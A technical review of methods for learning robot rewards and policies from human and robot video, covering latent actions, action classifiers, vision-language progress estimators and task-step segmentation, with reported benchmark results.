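A robot that can estimate the value of latent actions still needs a decoder, trained on some recordings with real actions, to turn each latent action into a motor command. In *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that picking the latent action with the highest value often fails at this stage. In a simulated cube-moving task, they took latent actions that were possible in one scene and searched for a way to perform them in other scenes. The search failed for 73% of them. A blend of two possible latent actions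 can also be impossible, just as averaging a path to the left of a table with a path to the right gives a path into the table.

Their method, LAPIS, chooses only among changes that occur in the recordings. It scores each recorded change for a given goal, keeps those that score above a learned threshold, and trains the policy to imitate them. They prove that if the decoder is ideal and each action always has the same result, an improvement among recorded latent actions carries over to the robot. If the reward also depends only on the scenes before and after each step, the best latent policy is also the best real one. This last condition excludes some things a household would care about, such as whether a pull strains the door's hinge, because two pulls that open the door equally far count as the same latent action.

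When 5% of the recordings included real actions, LAPIS moved a single cube to its target in 62% of attempts. Imitating all the recorded latent actions succeeded in 4%, and the best competing value-based method in 56%. When only 1% of the recordings included real actions, LAPIS still succeeded in 50%, while methods adapted to scarce labels reached at most 2%. LAPIS did worse at navigating mazes. In a medium-sized maze, it succeeded in 49% of attempts, compared with 89% for a competing method. All these recordings came from simulated agents, so LAPIS has yet to be tested on the clumsier movements of real people.

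### Head turns and other people

When someone wearing a camera turns left, every object in the picture moves right. A model that invents labels to predict the next frame can therefore improve its predictions by using some of them for head turns. Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (*Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, 2026) argue that pictures alone give no principled basis for deciding which changes count as the action, because different combinations of actions and outside events can produce the same change.

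In *EgoLAM*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects eight latent action models trained mostly on first-person video of people. They gave each model an image and a copy warped to look as if the camera had moved while the scene stayed still, then compared the model's response with its response to a real pair of frames. In seven of the eight models, the typical response to the simulated camera movement was at least as large as the response to the real change, and in one it was 1.6 times as large.

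The exception was their own model, EgoLAM, at 0.77. In training, it must recover the measured motion of both wrists from the latent action, and it receives the camera's motion separately, so the latent action does not need to describe head turns. But it also trains on warped images much like those in the test, and without that part of the training its ratio rises to 1.13. A test on real footage is therefore more convincing. On clips with large head turns, EgoLAM's estimates of how far a wrist had moved were off by 5.5 centimetres, compared with 9.6 for an earlier model, LAPA, although the clips with large and small turns also differed in how far the wearer's head shifted position.

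Wrist and camera measurements are available for collections such as EgoVerse but not for most web video. *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) describes how to estimate the camera's motion from the background, since a head turn shifts the whole picture while a hand changes only part of it. To deal with other moving things in the scene, *Segment to Focus* (2026) uses masks to pick out the relevant parts of the image. A small number of true action labels also helps. In simulated tests with moving distractors, *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) reports that a standard latent action model did worse than simpler methods that used only the labelled recordings, but improved significantly when those labels were added to its training.

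Head turns and bystanders probably distort learned values in different ways. Separate labels for pulling the handle while looking left and pulling it while looking right do no harm, by the refinement theorem. But a model with only eight labels may use most of them on head turns, so that pulling and not pulling share a label. A bystander causes the same error as a lucky latch. If the wearer sits at the table while somebody else opens the microwave, the scene moves towards the goal, and a value function may learn that sitting down helps open the door. Intention-conditioned values have this weakness too, because the advantage depends only on how the scene changed, not on who changed it.

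Removing all trace of head movement could also discard useful information. People move their heads to see what they are doing, so *ActiveMimic* (2026) treats camera motion as an action and trains a model to predict it together with wrist motion. This may add little for a robot with a fixed camera, but a robot with a movable camera has to look inside a cupboard before taking out a mug.

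## Recognising the action and using the recogniser as a reward

Something-Something needs no invented labels, because each clip comes with the phrase that a crowd worker acted out, such as "Moving [something] closer to [something]". Version 2 has 174 of these phrases, and each one is a class that stays the same whatever object fills the gap. A network that learns to tell the classes apart takes in a clip and gives each class j a raw score oⱼ. It then converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

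pⱼ = exp(oⱼ) / Σ exp(oᵢ)

An engineer can use this network as a reward function. The robot attempts a task on camera, the network processes the clip, and the probability it assigns to the desired class becomes the reward. If the robot pushes a cup and the network gives "Pushing [something] from left to right" a probability of 0.7, the reward is 0.7. This doesn't require anyone to measure the cup's position or take a picture of the goal.

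### Concept2Robot

In *Concept2Robot*, Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues (2020) first trained a separate policy for each task in simulation, using reinforcement learning with a classifier's score as the reward. They then trained a single policy to imitate all the others, given a written instruction and a picture of the scene. This policy learned to perform a large percentage of the 78 tasks and could follow some new instructions that resembled the old ones.

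Singh and Liao, in *Concept2Robot 2.0*, later modified the first stage and describe how it works. A network called the actor looks at the starting picture and the instruction and plans the whole motion in advance, as a final gripper position plus forces for 49 time steps. The simulator runs the motion without corrections and renders a video, which the classifier scores once. A second network, the critic, learns to predict that score by minimising

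(r − Q(s, a))²

where r is the score, s is the picture and instruction, and a is the whole motion. The actor learns to produce motions to which the critic gives a high Q.

A high score doesn't guarantee success, so Shao and colleagues wrote a separate success test for each task. In 100 attempts per task, the original system succeeded 88% of the time at moving one object closer to another, 95% at pushing an object from left to right, 88% at pulling one in the same direction, and 51% at putting one object behind another. These tasks were easier than they sound. Canberk notes in *State of Video Understanding Models as Robot Task Verifiers* that the robot could succeed with one straight movement in the scenes for pushing, grasping and opening a drawer. Singh and Liao's results are consistent with this, since a version of the original system that planned only the final position did about as well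 on three of the four tasks.

### One score for 49 moves

Unlike a single frame, a whole clip shows whether a half-open drawer is opening or closing, but the robot gets no feedback until the clip ends.

Suppose a robot tries twice to open a microwave, making the same first 30 moves each time. In the first attempt it keeps pulling, and the clip scores 0.80. In the second it lets go at move 31, the door swings shut, and the clip scores 0.10. The difference must come from the last 19 moves, but the scores don't show which of them mattered. A good progress estimate would have dropped just after move 31.

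Two real attempts rarely share 30 moves. If all 49 moves vary independently and contribute equally to the variance in score, each one accounts for 1/49 of it, so its correlation with the score is 1/7. Over n attempts, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√n. A learner therefore needs about 200 attempts before the effect of a single move is twice the noise. According to Singh and Liao, the original agents usually trained for 100,000 attempts, which took weeks.

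Discounting makes the problem worse for a robot that chooses its moves one at a time. With γ = 0.9, a score of 0.80 after the 49th move is worth 0.80 × 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.005, at the first move. Concept2Robot avoids this by treating the whole motion as a single action, but then the robot can't react if the cup slips halfway through.

### Comparing the robot with one human video

A fixed list of classes also limits what anyone can ask the robot to do. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, replaced the list with a comparison. Their Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD) takes two videos and estimates the probability R that they show the same task. For a clip d, a second clip d⁺ of the same task and a third clip d⁻ of a different one, the loss is

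−E[log R(d, d⁺) + log(1 − R(d, d⁻))]

The paper omits the minus sign, but training needs it. If DVD scores the matching pair 0.9 and the other pair 0.2, the loss is 0.33. If it scores both pairs 0.5, the loss is 1.39.

The training clips came from up to 15 Something-Something classes and from 120 robot recordings of each of three tasks. Chen and colleagues drew about half the clips from the robot recordings, so a pair might show a person closing a box and a robot closing a drawer. Because the two clips look so different, the network has to rely on something they share other than appearance.

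To set a new task, a user supplies one video of a person doing it. The robot doesn't need to practise the task, because a separate network predicts what the camera would see after any given sequence of movements. In the simulated tests, the robot considered 100 random sequences of 20 movements. DVD compared each predicted video with the human one, and the robot carried out one of the five sequences that matched best. It did this three times per attempt. Getting a score only at the end of a clip is less of a problem here, because the robot can compare many predicted clips before it moves. However, the prediction network needed 10,000 episodes of random movement in each simulated scene, and the real arm needed about 75 hours of unattended data collection.

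The table gives success rates for three simulated tasks that did not appear in DVD's training pairs.

| DVD's training clips | Close a drawer | Turn a tap | Push a cup away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 20% | 9% | 32% | 20% |
| Robot only | 67% | 1% | 30% | 33% |
| Robot and 3 human tasks | 66% | 19% | 40% | 42% |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 59% | 17% | 56% | 44% |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 58% | 53% | 55% | 55% |
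| Robot and 12 human tasks | 32% | 49% | 57% | 46% |

Without human clips, the robot closed the drawer fairly often but almost never turned the tap. Chen and colleagues suspect that it moved to the same area whatever the human video showed. Human clips helped a lot with the tap and the cup, although performance on the drawer got worse as the researchers added more tasks. The tasks were also not entirely new to DVD, because its fixed video encoder had already been trained on all of Something-Something, including clips of people doing them.

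In experiments on a real arm, Chen and colleagues trained DVD with a file cabinet in the scene and tested it with a toy kitchen. One task was closing the kitchen door, a familiar action. The other was pushing a tissue box to the left, although the robot clips showed only pushes to the right. With DVD trained on robot clips alone, the arm succeeded in 5 of 20 trials with the door and 6 of 20 with the box, about as often as with random movement. Adding human videos of six tasks raised these counts to 13 and 14. Six was the best of the four numbers of human tasks they tried, so these results probably overstate the benefit, but the four versions still averaged about 10 successes out of 20 on each task.

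Adding human clips made DVD more useful as a reward, but its accuracy at its training task, measured on held-out clips, fell from 99% with robot recordings alone to 89% with 12 human tasks added. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the human clips are harder to match. Still, an engineer who chose a reward model by its accuracy would have picked the one trained only on robot recordings, and the robot couldn't turn the tap with that model.

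Chen and colleagues also ran their planner with Concept2Robot's classifier as the reward. In simulation, this averaged more than 20 percentage points below DVD, and the planner often pushed the cup away regardless of the task. On the real arm, it closed the toy kitchen door in 4 of 20 trials. Unlike DVD, the classifier had not been trained on robot clips, so part of the gap comes from the difference in training data.

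### The look of an action

A classifier needs only enough evidence to separate its classes. As with the clips of people pulling doors, the hand alone may be enough to identify a push. A gripper that sweeps just in front of the cup without touching it may then earn a high reward, especially if the camera angle hides the gap.

Something-Something has some protection against this. Its classes separate real actions from pretended ones and from attempts that have no effect, as *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes. But classifiers don't always learn the difference. *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (2026) tested a classifier on actions paired with unfamiliar objects. The classifier mislabelled 99% of the clips of people pretending to tear paper, most often as tearing it "just a little bit". It also mislabelled 69% of the clips of people closing drawers,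 most often as opening them. Opening was the most frequent action in the training clips with drawers, at about 37%, so the sight of a drawer was good evidence for "opening". A robot trained with this classifier as its reward could be rewarded for opening a drawer while pushing it shut.

The background can mislead a classifier in the same way. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) uses the term static bias for relying too much on the scene or the objects instead of the movement. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) reports that the bias in Something-Something V2 is mainly towards objects that appear often.

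*Disentangling Where and When* (2026) looks for this bias in 200 first-person clips from the EGTEA Gaze+ dataset by estimating how many of a clip's eight frames contribute motion that the classifier uses. For the five "wash" clips, the average was 0.8 frames, yet the classifier was about 90% confident, perhaps because it relied on the sink or the running water. The sample is small, but the paper suggests a test that would suit any video reward, in which every frame is replaced with the same still picture. If the score for washing barely changes, a robot could earn it by holding a plate under a tap.

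Canberk found a further problem with robot clips when using VideoMAE, a classifier for the 174 classes. A robot arm looks a bit like a tool, so it can raise the score for "pushing [something] with [something]". If only this class and plain "pushing [something]" matter, and their raw scores are 1 and 3, plain pushing has a probability of 0.88. If the arm raises the tool score to 4, the probability of plain pushing falls to 0.27, although its raw score is still 3. Canberk therefore suggests using the raw score as the reward, and in these tests it usually followed real success more closely than the probability did.

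The camera angle made an even bigger difference. When a simulated robot tried to pick up a banana, the correlation between the raw score and actual success was 0.87 from a low camera and 0.05 from above. In a second simulator, the correlation from the best view was 0.73 against a dark wood background but 0.43 against light wood. An engineer would therefore have to check the reward again after moving the camera or changing the table.

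### Adding failures

People in the training videos rarely fail, so a classifier that recognised movement perfectly could still give a high score to a robot that nearly closes a drawer. *Adapt2Reward* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes models that can tell opening from closing but may not notice when a drawer is left slightly open or slides open again. It combines human clips from Something-Something with 560 robot recordings per task, some of them failures.

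The method sorts the failed clips of each task into three groups by their visual features. For each group, it learns a short code that represents one way of failing, and adds this code to the written task description. Training makes successful clips more similar to the plain description and less similar to the three failure versions, and makes failed clips more similar to the version for their own group. The reward is the similarity between a robot's clip and the plain description.

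On four simulated tasks for which it had no robot recordings, Adapt2Reward succeeded 30% of the time with robot data alone and 69% with clips of six human tasks added. DVD's best result was 40%, and Concept2Robot scored 34%. Neither trained on failures, so the comparison reflects differences in data as well as method. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues found that removing the failures made Adapt2Reward substantially worse, and that labelling clips simply as successes or failures helped less than grouping them. On an unfamiliar task, the version with simple labels gave high rewards to failed attempts.

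Adapt2Reward was also less affected by clutter. When Yang and colleagues added unrelated objects to the scene, Concept2Robot's success at pushing a box from left to right fell from 91% to 37%, and Adapt2Reward's fell from 86% to 66%. All of these results come from simulation.

Examples of failure can also come from the robot's own practice. An article on Robohub explains that robots learn to exploit a simple success classifier, and that a method called VICE reduces this problem by training the classifier against the robot as it learns. The user supplies only pictures of success.

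### From class lists to instructions

Recognisers now usually take a written instruction instead of a class number, as Adapt2Reward does. An instruction can name the objects, whereas the class "pushing [something] off of [something]" is the same for a box on a book and a cup on a shelf. Developers now often use a large vision-language model to judge whether a task succeeded. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) includes clips of people, with questions such as whether the person successfully dipped a sponge, and *RoboJev* (2026) estimates the probability of success from an instruction and ten frames of a robot's attempt.

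Recent tests of success detection provide little evidence about the effect of human video by itself. *TOPReward* (2026) compares detectors on 279 robot attempts. Robometer's success detector, trained on both human and robot data, scores a random success above a random failure 93% of the time. A general vision-language model with no reward training does so 96.5% of the time. Some systems still use a separate source to judge success. ReWiND's reward model scores progress throughout an attempt, but its developers told Robohub in an interview that they rely on the environment to report whether the robot succeeded.

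Action classes remain useful for training. Alakuijala and colleagues built HOLD-R from a network already trained to classify Something-Something clips. *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* describes a similar approach for a robot's planner, which first learns to classify human actions and then adapts to robot demonstrations. Neither method uses the class probabilities to judge the robot.

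## Using vision-language models to estimate progress

A general vision-language model can often tell whether a robot has finished a task, so engineers have also tried using one to estimate progress throughout the task. This could save them from collecting footage for every new task, because the model's training data probably already includes many examples of common objects such as microwaves. The main difficulty is getting reliable progress estimates from what the model has learned.

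### Asking a general model

Generative Value Learning (GVL), which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the model an instruction and the frames of a video, and prompts it directly for a completion percentage for each frame. If the frames were in order, the model could write 10, 20, 30 and so on without using the images. GVL therefore shuffles the frames and puts the answers back in order afterwards. If the half-open microwave comes first and the closed one fourth, the model has to use the position of the door to score them.

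GVL's results depend heavily on the model it uses. *TOPReward* tested GVL on 33 collections of successful robot recordings and scored how well its percentages matched the true order of the frames, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. GVL scored 0.57 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.22 with Qwen3-VL and −0.02 with Molmo2, which are both open models. *ProgressLM* (2026) had also suggested that open models were not ready to estimate progress.

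The TOPReward team suspected that the open models understood the videos but were bad at producing numbers. Their method gives the model a video and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, then asks whether the statement is true. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the reward is

r = log p("True")

for the video up to the present moment. Suppose the probability is 0.01 when the hand reaches the microwave, 0.10 when the door starts to move and 0.60 when it is open. The reward then rises from −4.6 to −2.3 to −0.5. The team also tried using the probability of the whole instruction, but this worked less well. They suspect that an apple on the table makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot has peeled it.

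Using the probability that the model assigns to "True" raised Qwen3-VL's score from 0.22 to 0.87. With Gemini, the method scored 0.43, lower than GVL's score. Google's interface wraps every prompt in chat formatting, which can also lower the scores of open models considerably.

The team then used the rewards to weight demonstrations for imitation learning on a small robot arm. Each moment's weight was exp(0.2 × the rise in r), capped at 2. Over 60 trials on six tasks, counting partial successes as fractions, the robot scored 40.7 with the weights and 28.7 without them.

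### Making failures out of successes

An engineer can instead fine-tune a model on scored attempts. However, large collections of robot recordings, like human video, contain few failures. *ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created examples of failure from successful recordings in two ways.

The first way keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it is to clean the pot. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans the wrong instructions, a smaller model writes them out, and GPT-5 mini checks the results. The second way keeps the instruction and cuts the video short.

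Every attempt gets a score for its final state:

1. Nothing relevant to the task has changed.
2. There is a small but insufficient change.
3. There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
4. One minor requirement is unmet.
5. The task is complete.

In simulation, robots learned faster from a learned five-level score than from a learned judgment of whether they had succeeded. A continuous score worked about as well, but people find five levels easier to apply consistently.

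Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 45,072 scored episodes to make the RoboReward models, then tested them and 20 other models on 2,831 episodes that people had checked. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, at 0.67 levels, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69, GPT-5 at 0.81, Gemini 3 Pro at 0.85 and GPT-5.2 at 0.89. GPT-5 mini probably had an advantage, because the pipeline had discarded manufactured failures whose labels GPT-5 mini had rejected. The general models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may rank differently.

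It is less clear how much the manufactured failures helped. When the team left them out, the smaller model's overall error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. But on RoboArena, the part of the test with real robot failures scored by people, the error was 0.80 without the manufactured failures and 0.81 with them. Lee and colleagues point out that RoboArena covers only one robot platform and conclude that a general model needs the extra variety. The rest of the test contains only manufactured failures, though, so the model may have partly learned to recognise those. A test with real failures on many robots could distinguish between these explanations.

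The real-robot trials are better evidence for the model as a whole. A robot arm practised two new tasks for 6,000 steps each, with one reward at the end of each attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
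| A person | 75% | 90% |

Google trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for physical reasoning, including progress estimation. It still gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave 5 out of 5 when the robot was holding the monkey above the towel. On the drawer task, the difference between RoboReward and the person could easily be due to chance.

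### Comparing one attempt with another

Liang and colleagues found a way to use real failures when they built Robometer. If a robot half opens a microwave, loses the handle and tries again, it is hard to say how much progress each frame shows, and paying people to label the frames would be expensive. But the attempt clearly went worse than one that ended with the door open. Robometer therefore learns from pairs of videos as well as from single frames. Its training loss is

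L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference

The progress term compares the model's estimate for each frame with the frame's position in a successful recording, using ten bins much as TimeRewarder uses 20. The success term penalises wrong predictions of whether the task is done, with weights adjusted because finished frames are rare. The preference term is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the better of two attempts. This loss is 0.22 when p is 0.8, and 0.69 when p is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

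A failed recording without progress labels contributes to training only through the preference term. The team created the pairs for this term automatically in three ways. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task. Others contain a video of the requested task and a video of a different task, which also gets a progress label of 0. The rest contain a normal video and a copy that runs partly or wholly backwards, so that the model learns to lower its estimate when a robot undoes its work.

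A robot in training receives only the progress and success outputs. The comparisons help indirectly, by changing the network that all three outputs share. Liang and colleagues tested this on six sets of robot recordings outside the training data, using Kendall's τ to measure how well the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts. Progress labels alone gave a τ of 0.29. Adding comparisons made without failed recordings raised it to 0.51, and adding the failed recordings raised it to 0.64. Of the three kinds of pair, removing the reversed videos lowered τ the most, to 0.48.

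Showing the model both videos at once also helped. When the model scored each video separately and was trained by comparing the scores, as Rank2Reward does with frames, τ was only 0.33.

In one robot trial, an arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes with Robometer's feedback, and to 55% with the smaller RoboReward model. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to score the result of an attempt, and this trial was harder because its scores were also used to end attempts.

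Evidence conflicts on whether Robometer beats an untrained model. Liang and colleagues ran TOPReward on Qwen3-VL and got a τ of only 0.13 on the ranking test. But *TOPReward* reports that the same model ordered frames slightly better than Robometer, scoring 0.87 against 0.84. The two teams used different recordings and measures, and perhaps different prompt formatting. An engineer choosing between the two methods should probably try both on the robot in question.

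### Judging a before and an after

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a model to compare two moments of the same attempt. The model receives the instruction, pictures of the start and the goal, and pictures of a "before" scene and an "after" scene. It predicts how far the robot moved forward as a share of the work remaining, or how far it fell back as a share of the work already done. If Φ is progress from 0 to 1, the label is

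H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / (1 − Φ_before) for a step forward

H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / Φ_before for a step back

When the microwave door goes from 0.4 to 0.7, H is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If it falls back to 0.4, H is −0.3/0.7, or about −0.43. These shares keep the running total between 0 and 1 even when a prediction is wrong. A mistaken prediction of 0.9 for the first step would put the estimate at 0.94, whereas adding 0.9 directly to 0.4 would give an impossible 1.3.

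Errors can still build up over many steps, so the model also compares the present scene with the start and with the goal, then averages the three estimates. The estimates from the start and the goal tend to diverge in unfamiliar scenes, so an optional check reduces the update when they disagree. With the setting used in simulation, the model applies almost none of the usual update when the comparison with the start gives 0.8 and the comparison with the goal gives 0.4, but about 91% of it when they give 0.62 and 0.58.

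The reward is 1 for success plus a potential-based shaping term. With γ = 0.98, a robot that holds the door at an estimated progress of 0.9 loses 0.018 at each step under the shaping formula, but loses nothing if it is rewarded only for the change in progress. Tan and colleagues argue that the simpler reward lets a robot stay in a good position instead of risking the last move. On three real tasks, average success fell from 85.0% to 41.3% without the shaping formula. However, a task counts as done when the model's own progress estimate reaches 0.95. If that estimate is wrong, the success reward is wrong too, and shaping does not correct it because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

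In the best-known result, success rose from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or an hour of practice, after one demonstration. That demonstration was used only to adapt the reward model. The policy had first learned from 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person corrected unsafe moves during practice. The number of attempts is also defined as how many it took to reach 80% of the final success rate, which would be about 76% success.

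Over eight real tasks, the final success rate averaged 95.2%, compared with 68.0% for practice with a success signal alone. In simulation, the two final rates were almost the same, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but the robots needed 395 attempts instead of 560 to get most of the way to their final rate. Without the single demonstration, the reward model sometimes rewarded bad moves in unfamiliar situations, and success on the three-task test fell from 85.0% to 63.2%.

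### Cost, fine detail, memory and wording

These models are large, and a robot may need many scores per attempt. TOPReward reruns the model on each longer stretch of video, and Robometer does the same for each frame it scores. Robo-Dopamine makes three comparisons per step, using images from several cameras. Liang and colleagues added the rewards to the robot's stored experience afterwards so that the robot didn't have to wait for them. RoboReward avoids most of this computation by scoring each attempt once. The models differ even more in the computation needed for training. Robometer took about two days to train on four GPUs, and the larger Robo-Dopamine model took 14 days on 128.

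Small differences in position are hard to see, especially when a hand or gripper blocks the camera. Earlier reward models, including Video-Language Critic (2024), rely on a single view. Tan and colleagues had models sort 180 robot attempts at stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk into successes, partial successes and failures. Their model was right 84% of the time with one camera and 93% with several. GPT-5 also got 84%, and the general models often classified near misses as successes. GVL got 37%, slightly above the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common answers. More cameras do not solve every problem, since Robometer can miss a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

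Memory is limited too. Robometer receives only eight frames, always including the first and the current one. In a four-minute recipe, the frames would be about 34 seconds apart, so the model could easily miss someone adding salt. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot reliably remember particular events in very long tasks. RoboReward leaves such tasks to future work.

The wording of the instruction also changes the score. When a robot made coffee, Robometer's estimate stalled or sometimes fell if the instruction was brief. With a more detailed instruction, the estimate rose through steps such as picking up the pod and closing the lid. The robot may therefore get worse feedback when a user writes only "make coffee" than when the user lists the steps.

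A score has to depend on the instruction, or the robot could earn reward for the wrong task. To check this, the TOPReward team paired videos with instructions for other tasks. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a probability about 29 times lower. In a test of matching videos to their instructions across 20 tasks, TOPReward scored 0.42 and Robometer 0.15, compared with 0.05 for chance. Liang and colleagues had found Robometer the best of the models they compared in their own similar test.

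### How much of the training data shows people

Good results from these models do not on their own show that robots can learn rewards from watching people, so the table shows how much human video was used in the reward training itself.

| Model | Data for reward training | Share of human video | Comparison with the human video removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL and TOPReward | None | None | Not applicable |
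| RoboReward | 45,072 scored episodes | None | Not applicable |
| Robometer | 1,059,370 recordings | 3.5% from Epic-Kitchens; at most 6.9% in all | None |
| Robo-Dopamine | 27.2 million samples before augmentation | 26% | None |

The higher figure for Robometer includes every recording in four collections that pair people with robots, so the true share is lower. All five methods also build on general models whose original training may have included many videos of people. Nobody has measured how much any such videos contribute to the methods' progress estimates.

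The closest thing to a comparison of training with and without human video is a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data, which shows no people. Its τ on the ranking test was 0.55, compared with 0.64 for the full version. The full dataset also added hundreds of thousands of robot recordings and many more failures, so human video probably accounts for only part of that gain.

Robometer used human videos from Epic-Kitchens only for comparisons, because Liang and colleagues found the dataset's descriptions and end times too unreliable for progress labels. They report, without figures, that in early experiments training on Epic-Kitchens alone helped the model predict rewards for robots, while training on EgoDex alone did not. They suggest that the varied, cluttered kitchens may have made the difference. The EgoDex result matters for Robo-Dopamine, which took 92% of its human samples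 from that dataset. Its model orders the frames of EgoDex videos well, but this does not show that training on those videos improved its scores for robots.

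## Splitting long tasks into steps and rewarding each step

Eight frames are too few to follow a four-minute recipe. Adding frames solves only part of the problem, because a long task can look the same at two different points and people spend very different amounts of time on each part.

Suppose a person makes tea in four steps: put a tea bag in a cup, pour in hot water, let the tea steep, then take out the bag and add milk. A low camera that cannot see into the cup records the same image just before the person pours the water and halfway through steeping, with the kettle on its base and the cup beside it. A model given only the current image gives both moments the same score, an average of the two correct scores.

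*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* tests a way to avoid this averaging in robot tasks. Its model uses a memory of earlier frames to predict a probability for each of 201 levels of progress, then picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate. When a robot scanned and stored medicine bottles, this method had an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 for taking the median of the same model's distribution. On a parcel task with almost no mistakes, the two methods performed similarly.

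Uneven timing affects the training labels themselves. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SARM* that labels based on elapsed time can give a fully flattened T-shirt any score from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the person spent flattening it and how long they spent folding it. Splitting the task into steps and scoring each one can reduce both problems, but an engineer first has to find the steps.

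### Finding steps in instructional video

The most direct source of steps is video in which people have already marked them. COIN names each step and gives its start and end times in about 11,800 web videos of 180 tasks. *REMAP* (Chandra and Roy, 2025) reports that CrossTask has 2,763 videos of 18 main tasks, totaling 213 hours. Marking steps by hand is expensive, so these collections cover only a small part of what people do at home.

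HowTo100M is much larger, but it comes with the presenter's speech instead of step labels. A model can learn from this speech by making a clip's features similar to those of words spoken around the same time and different from those of other words. This works less well when the speech does not match the picture, which happens often.

Ego4D's written narrations are a cleaner source, because annotators wrote them to describe what the camera wearer did. Zenotto, Peirone and colleagues (2026), in *HiERO-StepG @ Ego4D Step Grounding Challenge*, trained a model on 3.8 million pairs of clips and narrations. To find the steps of a new video, the model takes a written list of them and measures how well each step i matches each moment t, which gives a similarity S(i, t). It then picks one moment pᵢ for each step so as to maximise

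Σ S(i, pᵢ)

while requiring that no step comes more than one second before the step listed ahead of it. This requirement raised the share of steps found on the validation videos from 15.7% to 35.3%. However, the method receives the steps in the order in which they occur in that video, and a recipe does not guarantee this order.

The challenge measures accuracy by intersection over union, the time shared by the predicted and true intervals divided by the total time they cover. In 2026 the winning team's first guess reached an intersection over union of at least 0.3 for 63.0% of steps and at least 0.5 for 54.2%. HiERO-StepG came second, with 56.3% and 40.2%, without training on marked step boundaries. The best 2025 result in the comparison was 42.0% and 32.8%.

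These figures overstate how useful the predictions are for rewards. If someone pours water from second 20 to second 40, a guess of seconds 30 to 50 counts as correct at the looser threshold, because the two intervals share 10 of the 30 seconds they cover, an overlap of 0.33. A reward model trained on that guess would learn that pouring starts when the cup is already half full.

### Steps without labels, and steps in words

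A model can also discover steps without labels or narration by comparing several videos of the same task. REMAP matches the frames of two videos using optimal transport, which finds the overall pairing with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for pairing two frames depends on how different they look and how well their timing fits. According to Chandra and Roy, earlier methods tried to match nearly every frame, so a shot of someone waiting could be paired with a shot of someone pouring. REMAP adds an imaginary frame that takes any frame without a good match, at a fixed penalty. The matching trains the features that describe each frame. REMAP then uses these features to group all the frames into steps, and orders the steps by their average position in the videos.

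REMAP extends the approach of *Procedure Learning via Regularized Gromov-Wasserstein Optimal Transport* (2025), which had improved on earlier methods by about 15%. The measure is F1, which combines the share of frames assigned to a step that belong to it with the share of the step's frames that the method finds. REMAP added up to 4.45 percentage points on first-person video and an average of 17.15 points on CrossTask and a similar collection, ProceL. The relative gains Chandra and Roy report imply scores of roughly 43% and 59%. The discovered steps also have no names, so someone has to look at each group of frames and decide what it shows.

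Large vision-language models can name the steps. In *ProcVLM*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave one a whole recording and had it write a plan for the task and mark the start and end of each step. They did this for about 400,000 recordings of real and simulated robots, then trained a smaller model, also called ProcVLM, on the results. On robot recordings from familiar collections, the smaller model scored an F1 of 0.69 for step boundaries, compared with 0.52 for GPT-5.4. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the scores were 0.58 and 0.49. Newer general models may do better, and the test included no videos of people.

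### AVID: a classifier for each stage

Smith, Dhawan and colleagues (2019), in *AVID*, turned the steps of human videos into rewards for a real robot arm. They filmed people making coffee and taking a cup out of a drawer, then translated the videos into pictures of the robot doing the same thing. The translation uses two networks, G from human pictures to robot pictures and F in the other direction. Training rewards translations that look real and penalises

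‖x − F(G(x))‖ + ‖y − G(F(y))‖

where x is a human picture and y a robot picture. A picture that passes through both networks should therefore come back unchanged. This needs no matching pairs of human and robot pictures.

In AVID, the user marks the frame where each stage ends in each video. AVID then trains one classifier per stage, using the translated versions of these frames as successes and all other robot pictures as failures. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's success probability. When this probability passes 0.8, the robot prompts a person to confirm success with a key press. If the probability stays too low or the person says no, the robot tries to return to the end of the previous stage, using that stage's classifier as its reward, and then tries again. Pictures that the classifier wrongly accepted become new examples of failure.

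The table gives the number of complete successes in ten trials.

| Training | Make coffee | Take cup from drawer |
|---|---|---|
| AVID | 8 | 7 |
| Imitating whole translated videos | 0 | 0 |
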